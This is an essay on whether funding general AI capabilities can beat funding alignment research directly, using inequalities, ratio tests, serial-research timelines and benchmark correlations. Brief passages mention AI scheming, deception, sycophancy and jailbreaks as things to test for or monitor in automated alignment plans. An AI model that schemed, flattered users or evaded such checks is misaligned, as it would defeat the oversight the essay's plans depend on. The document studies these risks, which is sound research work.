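# General AI Capabilities Work: Its Value for Alignment and Its Benefits for Other Problems

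## What is being compared

A funder who wants to reduce the dangers of advanced AI can choose between two kinds of grant. One pays for work that makes AI models reason better in general, for example through new training methods or more computing power. The other pays for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The alignment grant addresses the danger directly. The reasoning grant probably does less for alignment per dollar, but chemists, doctors, economists and alignment researchers can all use the improved models. People disagree about whether the combined benefits to all these fields can exceed the benefit of the alignment grant.

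Something close to the reasoning grant already exists. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe three benchmarks they built at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and the AI company Anthropic. The benchmarks measure conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning on questions whose answers nobody can readily check, as in philosophy or strategy. They argue that once models can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, AI might produce far more of it than people do unaided, so it matters a great deal how early models reach that point relative to gaining more dangerous abilities. As of August 10, 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on an index whose practical ceiling they put at around 91. Cooper and colleagues want to improve chosen skills and leave others alone, which is a narrower proposal than making models better at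 everything. Still, plenty of people besides alignment researchers would pay for a model that argues well about hard questions, so the work may not stay limited to those skills.

### The terms

General capabilities work is research, engineering or spending that makes AI systems better at a wide range of tasks. Designing a faster chip is a clear example. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) has a questionnaire that researchers can use to judge whether their project counts as general capabilities work, and *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) reproduces its list of general goals. The list includes efficiency, data compression, reasoning and planning, but also helpfulness and following clear instructions, which many people would consider alignment.

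Alignment work concerns what a system is trying to do, while capability concerns how well it succeeds, so a very competent system with the wrong aims still has an alignment problem. The word "pursue" marks this distinction. The confusion comes from reading "what the developers intend" loosely. The developers of a chess program intend it to win, so if alignment meant giving developers what they want, every extra win would be progress on alignment, and the two categories would be the same.

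Some work is both alignment work and capabilities work, even when the two terms are strictly distinguished. Training on human feedback is an example. People rate or compare a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method lets developers teach a goal that they cannot write down as a formula, which is clearly an alignment problem. It also makes the model more useful at nearly everything. In its risk assessment, *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialized feedback, expresses the hope that better feedback methods will help with tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research. It also concedes that better reward models may make leading systems more capable and so hasten the risk the researchers worry about.

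Targeted work is work aimed at one problem, such as alignment or malaria. To compare it with general work, a funder needs the marginal cost-effectiveness of each, which is the good done by the next dollar or the next researcher, given what people already spend. This can be low even in a valuable field. AI could turn out to be the most useful technology in history, and funding it could still be a poor use of a philanthropist's next dollar, because companies already pay to develop better models they can sell.

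### Three effects of general capabilities work

General capabilities work can help alignment, help with other problems, and accelerate AI. In practice these effects occur together, but their sizes depend on quite different facts.

More capable models can help alignment partly by doing some of the research. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a study of whether AI agents, working as automated researchers, can carry out the training that reduces common failures in other models. The failures include deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. These failures are useful as a test partly because many of them already have public benchmarks for measuring the agents' success, which much alignment research lacks. Capability can also help without any research, since a stronger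 language model is better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, as the AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* points out. The same textbook warns that stronger reasoning may also make a model better at deceiving people, so the net effect on alignment is not guaranteed to be positive.

The benefits for other problems range from medicine to mathematics. In a small example from particle physics, physicists had long assumed that a certain class of scattering amplitudes for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, are zero at the simplest level of approximation. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports that these amplitudes are nonzero under particular conditions, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula, which an internal OpenAI model proved. The roundup treats the result as new and leaves open how far the method generalizes.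 The prospect of this one result would not have justified building a general language model, so the argument for general work relies on there being a great many such benefits, some of them much larger.

Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. When it is a side effect of a project with some other purpose, it is called a capability externality. The main worry is that acceleration leaves less time to solve alignment. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lays out an argument in the other direction. Future technologies such as synthetic biology could let almost anyone cause a catastrophe, and an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would probably help humanity survive that danger. If superintelligence comes early, humanity faces only the risk from AI, instead of having to survive the other technologies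 first and then face that risk anyway. This argument works only if the risk from AI is not much larger at the earlier date, which people who want more time for alignment deny.

Even someone who is sure that acceleration raises risk has to decide how heavily to count the harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the problem as one for a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses on behalf of everyone. In one version of the model, the rate at which extinction threatens rises with consumption C:

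m = m̄ (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1)))

Here m̄ is the ceiling that the extinction rate approaches as consumption grows without limit, and ζ sets how quickly the rate approaches it. Faster AI-driven growth therefore raises both consumption and extinction risk. Whether the planner accepts this tradeoff depends mostly on risk aversion, θ. If θ is above one, the planner tolerates only a very low m̄, however fast AI makes the economy grow. If θ is one or less, the planner tolerates a much higher m̄, especially when growth is faster. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about accelerating it because their risk aversion differs.

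### The comparison as an inequality

Suppose there are n problems worth working on, with alignment as one of them. For each problem i, let wᵢ be its importance weight, meaning the value of one unit of progress on it. Let gᵢ be the progress that a dollar of general work brings on that problem, and tᵢ the progress that a dollar of work targeted at it brings. Finally, let h be the net harm that a dollar of general work does through acceleration. General work is the better use of the dollar only if

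w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ − h > the largest of w₁t₁, w₂t₂, …, wₙtₙ

The left side has a sum because the same improved model serves every problem at once. The right side has only the largest term because a dollar of targeted work goes to one project, and a sensible funder picks the best one. Splitting the dollar among several projects would yield a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest.

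If acceleration lowers risk on balance, h is negative, which raises the value of general work. The inequality also favors targeted alignment research by ignoring that it accelerates AI too, as training on human feedback did. But it undervalues that research by leaving out its side benefits for other problems.

Whether general capabilities work is worth more than targeted work can depend on how many other problems it helps. Suppose, hypothetically, that a grant for alignment research yields 10 units of importance-weighted value, and no other targeted grant yields more. The same money spent on general capabilities yields 2 units through alignment and 1 unit through each other problem. General work then yields 2 + 6 = 8 units with six other problems, 10 with eight, and 14 with twelve, so it is worth more than the alignment grant only with more than eight.

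These comparisons do not yet subtract h, the harm from acceleration. With twelve other problems, general work stays ahead only if h is below 4 units. With six, it could come out ahead only if acceleration lowered risk, with a benefit of more than 2 units. Estimating the real quantities is far harder than doing this arithmetic.

Now suppose that targeted work on each of the other problems yields 5 units. General work is then second best on every problem, with 2 units against 10 on alignment and 1 against 5 on each of the others. Someone who asks of each problem in turn whether general work is the best way to help will get "no" every time. Yet with twelve other problems, general work still produces more in total, 14 units against 10 for targeted alignment work. With six other problems it produces only 8, so helping a little with everything doesn't guarantee that general work is the better choice.

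The weights depend on whose lives count. A person-affecting view, in its simplest form, counts only the interests of people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), the philosopher Nick Beckstead illustrates the difference with a hypothetical country that sank into the sea a century ago. One could count only the people who drowned, or also everyone who would have lived there since. On the impersonal view, the loss from human extinction includes the whole future, so alignment and any extra risk in h both get an enormous weight. In the example with six other problems, halving the weight on alignment is enough to reverse the result, since the best targeted grant then yields 5 units and general work yields 1 + 6 = 7.

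### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of an older one about how to improve the very long-term future. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguished broad attempts from targeted ones. Improving education for talented young people is broad because its long-run value comes from ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth is targeted. Most options fall between the two.

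His arithmetic at first favors targeted work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Humanity's expected future is therefore at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years of civilization, whereas speeding up progress could realistically add a few decades.

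But Beckstead then adds the ripple effects of faster progress. His example is a century with a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war ends in extinction. If humanity completes that century's development in 99 years, and this makes the initial war 1% less likely, the risk of extinction falls by one in 100 million. Over 10 billion expected years, that is worth 100 years, a hundred times the year of progress itself. Beckstead calls the calculation speculative and is open to someone else producing one with the opposite sign, but he thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out. In the inequality, h could be positive or negative, and larger in size than the direct benefits of general work.

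The thesis does not settle where the best opportunities fall on the spectrum from broad to targeted work. Beckstead returned to the question in a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, and contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. Wiblin (2016) argued in a talk that long-run indirect effects are both very important and very hard to estimate, and he favored a mixture of targeted work on existential risk and the promotion of peace and wisdom. Wiblin reports that Beckstead had become less sceptical of targeted work by the time of the 2017 interview.

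*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, distinguishes two senses of "broad". An action can have many causal paths to its goal, or many steps along each path. Bed nets save lives by one short path, while promoting peace reduces existential risk by countless long ones. General capabilities work fits the first sense better, because it has many paths but their lengths differ a lot. A better model led to a formula for gluons in few steps, but getting from a better model to a cured disease takes laboratories, clinical trials and a health system that can deliver the drug.

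The best-known argument for broad work is its track record. Beckstead imagines a reader in 1500 who learns of telephones from a novel and wants future people to use them well. Trying to design telephones would be hopeless, and he would do more good by becoming a teacher. The essayist Gwern Branwen similarly argues that a person in 1500 who set out to prevent the end of humanity would have spent his life researching the Devil. According to the EA Forum entry, the philosopher Toby Ord replies that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, so targeted work can address specific risks that it could not in 1500. He also argues from marginal cost-effectiveness, since broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding. Ord's reply seems particularly strong for AI, because researchers can already run experiments on the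 systems that worry them.

The worry about acceleration has a separate origin. In 2002 Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*. He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to suppress, because no ban is completely effective and even one breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted to promote vaccines and antiviral drugs and delay biological weapons. The shorter phrase "differential development" also means speeding up technology that reduces risk relative to technology that increases it.

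The idea leaves open whether general AI capabilities should be promoted or slowed. Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting" because he thought it could help with a broad range of other threats. He acknowledged its dangers but thought that humanity would have to face them eventually. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* draws a different lesson from Bostrom's 2014 restatement of the principle: slowing synthetic biology and similar technologies would also let superintelligence arrive before them, without making it arrive sooner and leaving alignment researchers less time.

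## The case for paying for alignment directly

The simplest reason to pay for alignment directly is that it has a deadline. A malaria vaccine that arrives ten years late still saves lives from then on, but an alignment method that arrives after an AI catastrophe (human extinction, or permanent loss of control, caused by AI) saves nobody. People who favor direct funding therefore think the inequality above is misleading, because it adds progress on alignment to progress on other problems as if both kept their value whenever they came. If alignment succeeds, capable AI will help with disease and poverty anyway, perhaps a few years later than it would have with more money for capabilities. If alignment fails, most of that help never comes. On this view, general capabilities work mostly brings the other benefits forward, and uses up time that alignment researchers need. The delay still matters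 to people who would die during it, but a funder who accepts the argument will judge a project by how much it advances alignment and how much it shortens the time left for alignment research.

### The ratio test

Suppose dangerous AI arrives once the world has produced C more units of capability, and avoiding catastrophe takes A more units of alignment by then. Everyone else produces R units of alignment for each unit of capability. A new project adds a units of alignment and c units of capability. Since the project supplies c of the capability, everyone else supplies only C − c before the danger arrives, and they produce R(C − c) units of alignment along the way. Alignment therefore comes in time if

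R(C − c) + a ≥ A

Without the project, the condition is RC ≥ A. The project changes the left side by a − Rc, so it helps only if a is greater than Rc. For any project that adds some capability, this means

a/c > R

Here Rc is the alignment work that other people would have done in the time the project removes. The fraction a/c is the project's dual-use ratio. It is more informative than a label of "alignment" or "capabilities" for work that is both, such as training on human feedback. Critics often complain that this method helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product, but much less with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. They accept that a is positive but think it is too small relative to c.

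If C = 1,000 and R = 0.05, the world is on course for 50 units of alignment. A project with 10 units of capability and 1 of alignment raises the total to (0.05 × 990) + 1 = 50.5. A project with the same capability and only 0.3 units of alignment lowers it to 49.8. The first project turns failure into success if success takes 50.2 units, but neither project changes the outcome if it takes 80.

The test has a weakness when R is very small. Suppose R is 0.001, so the world is on course for a single unit of alignment. A project that produces 10 units of capability and 0.02 of alignment now passes, because it raises the total to 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01, although it produces 500 times as much capability as alignment. Almost any AI company with a small safety team could justify itself this way. But if success takes 50 units of alignment, getting from 1 to 1.01 is no use. Even if the whole world adopted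 that project's ratio, it would produce only 2 units before the danger arrived.

A stricter test requires a/c to exceed A/C, so the project must supply a larger share of the alignment still needed than of the capability still to come. If all work met this standard, alignment would be ready in time. A single funder also has good reason to use it, because one project can decide the outcome only where the world is already close to success, and there R is close to A/C. Someone who thinks R is probably tiny, but might rise a lot as governments and companies take the danger seriously, should ask how the project does if R rises. In the example, the project's ratio would then have to exceed 0.05, and at 0.002 the project makes things worse. A low R is therefore a weak justification for a project with a low ratio, though nobody can measure A or C well enough to apply the stricter test precisely.

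### Time that more researchers cannot replace

Both versions of the test put all alignment work into one total, so ten people working for a year count the same as one person working for ten. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group, thinks this misses the main constraint, which is the time needed for work that can't be done in parallel. He supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 can be done in parallel, in pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. (He considers 1,800 people over ten years more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The remaining 100 person-years fall into four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it completes all 900 person-years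 of parallel work, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces.

Hiring more people doesn't solve this, because each step needs the result of the step before. Four people, one on each piece, finish after 25 years, and so do four hundred. The project in Soares's example supplies 90% of the alignment and, if capability grows steadily, uses up about 8% of the time. It therefore passes even the stricter ratio test, but it still causes the catastrophe.

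Soares expects such long serial pieces because of the history of mathematics and physics. He doubts that anyone could have reached something like general relativity without spending years rebuilding the relevant concepts. He also thinks that fields often build on subtly bad concepts until a new generation knows enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years of frantic work by a huge field won't be enough. These examples are some evidence for his view, but the work may have taken longer than it had to.

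More recent work in economics supports the general point about serial work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Research by AI systems would face similar limits. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but each training run still includes computations that depend on earlier ones. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating each other's work.

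Trammell's argument covers research in general and AI research in particular, so it partly counts against Soares's position. If capabilities research also has long serial steps, then extra money speeds it up less, and alignment researchers have more time. Trammell treats the size of the effect as an empirical question that people have barely studied. He suggests giving a fixed research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring when additional agents stop helping. The same experiment on an alignment problem would give direct evidence about Soares's model.

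The model's result also depends heavily on the assumption that the serial work takes 25 years. If it takes 15, losing two of the 26 years still leaves nine to spare, and a project that finishes the parallel work is excellent. If it takes 30, alignment comes too late whether or not the project goes ahead. The two lost years decide the outcome only if the serial work takes between 24 and 26 years.

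Nobody knows how long it takes, so a funder has to weigh the chance of landing in that narrow range against the chance that the parallel work would otherwise remain unfinished. Let T be the number of years left and d the number the project removes. Suppose the serial work is equally likely to take any length from zero up to some figure well beyond T, and let q be the probability that other people would finish the parallel work in time anyway. Without the project, the chance of success is proportional to qT. With it, the chance is proportional to T − d. The project is worth it only if

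q < (T − d)/T

If 26 years remain and two are lost, the project helps unless others were more than 92% likely to finish the parallel work anyway. The threshold falls to 80% with ten years left and 50% with four. Soares expects a handful of years at most after early general AI exists, and he thinks the parallel work is not the bottleneck, so for him T is small and q is high. Anyone who shares both beliefs should reject the trade, but someone who thinks decades remain, or that alignment is mostly a matter of running many experiments, should often accept it.

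AI might also speed up the serial work. Suppose that AI systems double the speed of serial research for the last six years before dangerous systems arrive. In the 26-year case, researchers then get 20 ordinary years and six that count double, for 32 years' worth of work, which is more than the 25 they need. If a project brings all of this forward by two years, they lose two ordinary years but keep the whole fast period, which leaves 18 + 12 = 30, still enough. If a project brings forward the dangerous systems but not the helpful ones, it shortens the fast period by two years, and they lose four years' worth of work. So even if AI does much of the research, acceleration still reduces how much gets done in time, but it is less likely to leave too little.

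Soares accepts some alignment research that could also advance capabilities. For example, he favors theoretical work on minds and optimization, because he thinks it makes progress on the serial part and because the people who do it rarely publish record-breaking results. He mainly criticizes people at AI companies who justify capabilities work by pointing out that it helps alignment a little. It isn't always clear which projects he means. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, where Soares presented the model, asked which parts of Anthropic's research use up serial time. The commenter understood Soares to mean that even Anthropic's work on how language models compute their answers mostly speeds up parallel research.

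### Adding alignment without capability

A project can avoid these tradeoffs by adding hardly any capability. When c is close to zero, a/c is large whatever the value of R, and the project uses up no serial time. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika recommend roughly this in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and suggest that more cautious researchers try to avoid capability gains altogether.

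Their questionnaire has fifteen questions, six of them on this balance. Researchers first explain how their work improves safety more than capabilities, and then describe a way in which it could hasten the danger. The other four questions are boxes to tick:

- Does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers already study?
- Does it serve general goals such as reasoning?
- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do at the skill in question?
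- Does the work advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities?

A tick counts as evidence against the project without settling the matter.

Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in the questionnaire for several existing papers. An easy case is adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on inputs altered to fool it. It lowers accuracy on ordinary images and takes more compute, so it is hard to mistake for capabilities work. A harder case is Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. The work included speeding up text generation with GPT-2, an early language model, so that the experiments would finish in reasonable time. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this contributes to capabilities research, but they leave the box for general goals unticked because other tools already offered similar speedups. So even a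 checklist that aims for zero capability gain relies on a judgment about what other people would have done anyway.

The last of the four boxes is the most relevant to the choice between the two grants. Explaining it, Hendrycks and Mazeika claim that advancing capabilities to advance safety "is not necessary", since rapid progress has already given safety researchers plenty to work on. They add that general capabilities are obviously not neglected, and that safety researchers can let everyone else improve the models and then use those models in their own research. This is a good argument against a small alignment group building more capable models just to have something to study, and it has become stronger as companies have spent more on AI. It is less decisive for a funder, because capability gains could be unnecessary for alignment research and still help it more per dollar than the next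 alignment grant would. The argument also leaves out the benefits to other problems.

A funder could try to keep the dual-use ratio high by paying only for the capabilities that alignment research lacks. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the objection that what holds back alignment research also holds back capabilities research. If that is right, c rises along with a.

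It is also hard to measure a. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They combined the scores of several dozen language models on 12 capability tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score per model. They then correlated each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability. The correlations were high for two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences: 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

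A developer could therefore raise its score on these "alignment" benchmarks just by training a larger model. In the ratio test, a would then look large even if the project had added little except c. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety research. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. The correlations also don't rule out a contribution from alignment work, because the developers who spend most on computing power may also spend most on alignment. But the result suggests that a funder should ask for evidence that a project improves safety at a given level of capability.

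### Accelerating on purpose

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI above 10% should consider faster public progress in AI capabilities "obviously bad" and demand overwhelming evidence before making an exception. Some people concerned about AI risk defend capability gains as harmless or even helpful to alignment. But companies and investors reward these gains with money and prestige, so people will find plausible arguments for them whether or not the arguments are true. And a single group can act on such an argument without anyone else's agreement.

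Conjecture rejects the defense that somebody else would soon have made the same advance. It argues that AI progress is roughly exponential for long stretches, so a small push early on has large effects later, and that the pushes add up if every alignment researcher reasons this way. A reply in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* convincingly answers the first point. If capability grows exponentially, a project brings the dangerous level forward by exactly the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. For example, if capability doubles every year, a 1% jump brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whether the jump comes early or late. The effect grows only if the jump also changes something else, such as how much investors spend. Conjecture thinks that impressive results attract investment, but that claim needs its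 own evidence. The second point still holds, since a hundred such jumps would bring later milestones forward by more than a year.

The other defense is that capabilities work closes overhangs, which are gaps between what existing AI systems could do and what people have so far got them to do. If researchers leave a gap open, someone may close it suddenly later, when systems are more powerful and there is less time to react. Conjecture answers that closing an overhang means discovering capabilities faster. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Conjecture thinks progress was slower while only a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique. A commenter disputes this history and doubts that the delay had much effect.

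The same commenter illustrates the overhang argument with numbers. Suppose a project makes AI a year more advanced in appearance today. Dangerous AI might then arrive only half a year sooner, because building chips and training people take time regardless. Alignment researchers lose a year now and get half a year back later. If a year close to the danger is worth two years now, because researchers can study more relevant systems and more people take the problem seriously, the gain offsets the loss. In Soares's model, consecutive years count equally whenever they come, so researchers lose half a year overall. The commenter thinks faster progress was good on balance until around GPT-3, in 2020, and has probably been harmful since. Conjecture puts the turning point at about GPT-2, a year earlier, so by 2023 the two sides agreed that faster progress was probably bad and disagreed mostly about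 how bad.

Alignment research also advances capabilities as a side effect, and another commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* estimates the harm from three guesses. The guesses are that people working on existential safety make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers, that if they ignore side effects they advance capabilities about 10% as much as they would by working on capabilities directly, and that a month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of safety research does good. Multiplying these gives a harm equal to 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work, and the commenter's best guess is about 1%. On these figures, alignment researchers who gave up promising topics to avoid advancing capabilities would usually lose more than they gained. The commenter reports that many people in the field would replace the 10% in the second guess with something like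 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work, which would make the side effects a major consideration.

The same guesses give a rough value for h, the harm from acceleration. Someone funded to work on capabilities counts as one full capabilities researcher, so they do between 10% and 100% as much harm as an alignment researcher does good. In the earlier example, where the alignment grant yields 10 units, h would be between 1 and 10 if the two grants pay for equal numbers of researchers. General work that also helped with twelve other problems was the better choice in that example only if h was below 4. The guesses therefore don't settle which grant is better, but they make it unlikely that a funder can ignore h.

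These comparisons all assume that the alignment grant produces some progress on alignment. The estimate's author suspects that many people who worry about side effects really doubt this, and points out that research that doesn't help would be a waste even if it had no side effects. That doubt counts against the alignment grant, but it supports the capabilities grant only if more capable AI would make better progress on alignment than today's researchers do.

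## The case that more capable AI is how alignment gets solved

People who expect more capable AI to help alignment research often argue that it is hard to study systems that don't exist yet. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, a 2022 LessWrong post, is by someone who gave up AI strategy research for this reason. Every conclusion depended on what advanced AI would look like, and one wrong assumption could make a whole paper worthless. Alignment research was in a similar position until deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced language models. Redwood Research could then study these models, believing that their problems resembled those of later systems. InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, produced confident, made-up answers when it lacked the relevant information, which gave researchers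 a simple case of something like deception. Companies also had a commercial reason to work on this problem, since customers want correct answers.

The post also makes a version of the overhang argument, that doing capabilities research now, before computing power grows further, would give researchers longer to study relevant systems. A commenter replies that this holds only if early research makes later progress more gradual. If it doesn't, bringing AI forward by some number of years is like putting every alignment researcher to sleep for that long. The commenter suspects that existing chips could already run superhuman AI once somebody finds the right algorithms. In that case only capabilities research is holding progress back, and starting it earlier would make superhuman AI arrive sooner without giving researchers more time to study relevant systems.

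Another commenter compares ten years before dangerous AI, with the relevant kind of system available only for the last two, to six years with it available throughout. Suppose a year of research with such a system is worth p years without one. The ten years are then worth 8 + 2p and the six years 6p, so the shorter period is better if p is above 2. But this trade is available only once. If researchers already have the relevant kind of system, the comparison is 10p against 6p, and the longer period is better. The argument for acceleration was therefore much stronger before language models existed. It still has some force if dangerous systems will differ from today's in ways that researchers can't anticipate.

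### Alignment methods that companies want anyway

An alignment tax is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. If the tax is high, companies that skip alignment gain an advantage. Some alignment researchers therefore look for methods with a negative alignment tax, which make a system more capable as well as better aligned. Companies would adopt such methods just to stay competitive.

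Training on human feedback is the standard example of work that makes a model both more capable and safer. It made GPT-4 far more useful than its base model and less likely to give dangerous answers. Supporters also hope for systems whose own goals include the interests of the people around them, because such goals might make a system both better at cooperating and safer.

Critics answer that the GPT-4 comparison mixes the effect of training a model to follow instructions with the effect of training it to refuse some requests. A base model often ignores instructions, so training it to follow them improves usefulness and alignment almost by definition. A harder test is to compare the finished model with one trained only to be helpful, with no refusals. Some customers might well find that model more useful, which would mean that refusals impose an alignment tax.

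A method can also improve today's products without making safe AI easier to build relative to dangerous AI. Suppose the quickest route to dangerous AI takes ten years and the quickest route to a safe equivalent takes fourteen. If a popular training method shortens both routes by a year, the safe system still arrives four years after the dangerous one.

Even a method that closes the gap is a poor reason to make the capabilities grant. Inventing the method is alignment work, and companies will then pay to spread it because it improves their products.

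### AI systems as alignment researchers

Most of the recent interest is in automated alignment research, meaning alignment work done mostly by AI systems. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher that works on "deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. By its own measurements, it already has a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic gives a more defensive reason, which is that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Some people hope that AI systems designing their own successors will find new ways to make models follow human intentions, but Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this process.

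The usual plan is to have each generation of AI help align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from the UK's AI Security Institute. People first build AI agents that can write code and run experiments, and check that the agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing their own goal). The agents then help to align the next generation and to estimate the probability that it isn't scheming either. If the estimate is good enough, the new generation joins the research, and people hand over more of the work each time. The hope is that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so that the older one can manage the extra research needed to align the newer one.

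This plan supports general capabilities work only if alignment output per unit of capability rises as AI improves, and rises before the danger does. Suppose people produce one unit of alignment a year until dangerous AI arrives, and from some earlier date helpful AI adds k units a year. A project brings the helpful AI forward by s years and the dangerous AI forward by d years. People then lose d years of their own work, and the period with AI help changes by s − d years. The project increases the total only if

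k(s − d) > d

If AI adds five times what people produce, a project that brings the danger forward by one year has to bring the help forward by more than 1.2 years. If both come forward equally, the project reduces the total however large k is, as in the earlier example of serial research. What matters is the length of the period between helpful AI and dangerous AI, and general capabilities work has no obvious tendency to lengthen it. (Improving only the skills that alignment research needs might.)

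Slowing down once the help has arrived would also lengthen that period. With k at five, delaying dangerous AI by one year adds six units, one from people and five from AI. In its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to Scientific American, Anthropic also wrote there that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. Anthropic would have less reason to want that option if it were sure automated research would keep up by itself.

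### Which safety scores rise with capability

Capability could also reduce the amount of alignment work needed, if models become safer as they become smarter. The 2024 study of safety benchmarks by Ren and colleagues is an early large test of this. They combined 26 chat models' results on the 12 capability tests into one score per model. They first rescaled each test to have the same mean and variance, so that no test counted for more because of its units. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. A model's capability score is its value on this combination. Among the examples they list, scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

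Every safety benchmark is oriented so that a higher score means a safer model. A correlation of 100% means that the safety and capability rankings match exactly, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (researchers use it to study oversight of AI) | 88.8% |
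| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
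| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The high correlations mostly come from tests of what a model knows or understands, while correlations on tests of how a model behaves are low or negative. In this sample, more capable models were better at recognizing moral norms but more prone to flattery. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring each benchmark.

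Whether calibration appears to improve with accuracy can also depend on the formula used to measure it. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. Across chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error. For a model that is right with probability P at a given level of confidence, that term is P(1 − P). If one perfectly calibrated model always has 60% confidence and another always has 90%, both have zero calibration error, but the second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower Brier scores are better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated even though both are perfectly calibrated.

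Ren and colleagues conclude that if scores on a benchmark that measures something important for safety rise with capability, future models will probably improve on it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. That is a reason not to give the next alignment grant to that problem, but it doesn't justify funding capabilities instead, because companies already pay for the gains that would raise the score. The same gains also increase knowledge that is useful for weapons. And the score can still be too low when dangerous systems arrive.

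Later studies test parts of this picture on newer models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same concept rank models similarly. Tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks, and that companies often report no other bias score for a new model. A company could therefore report lower bias because its new model reasons better. Ren and colleagues found something similar in 2024 for BBQ questions with a clear answer.

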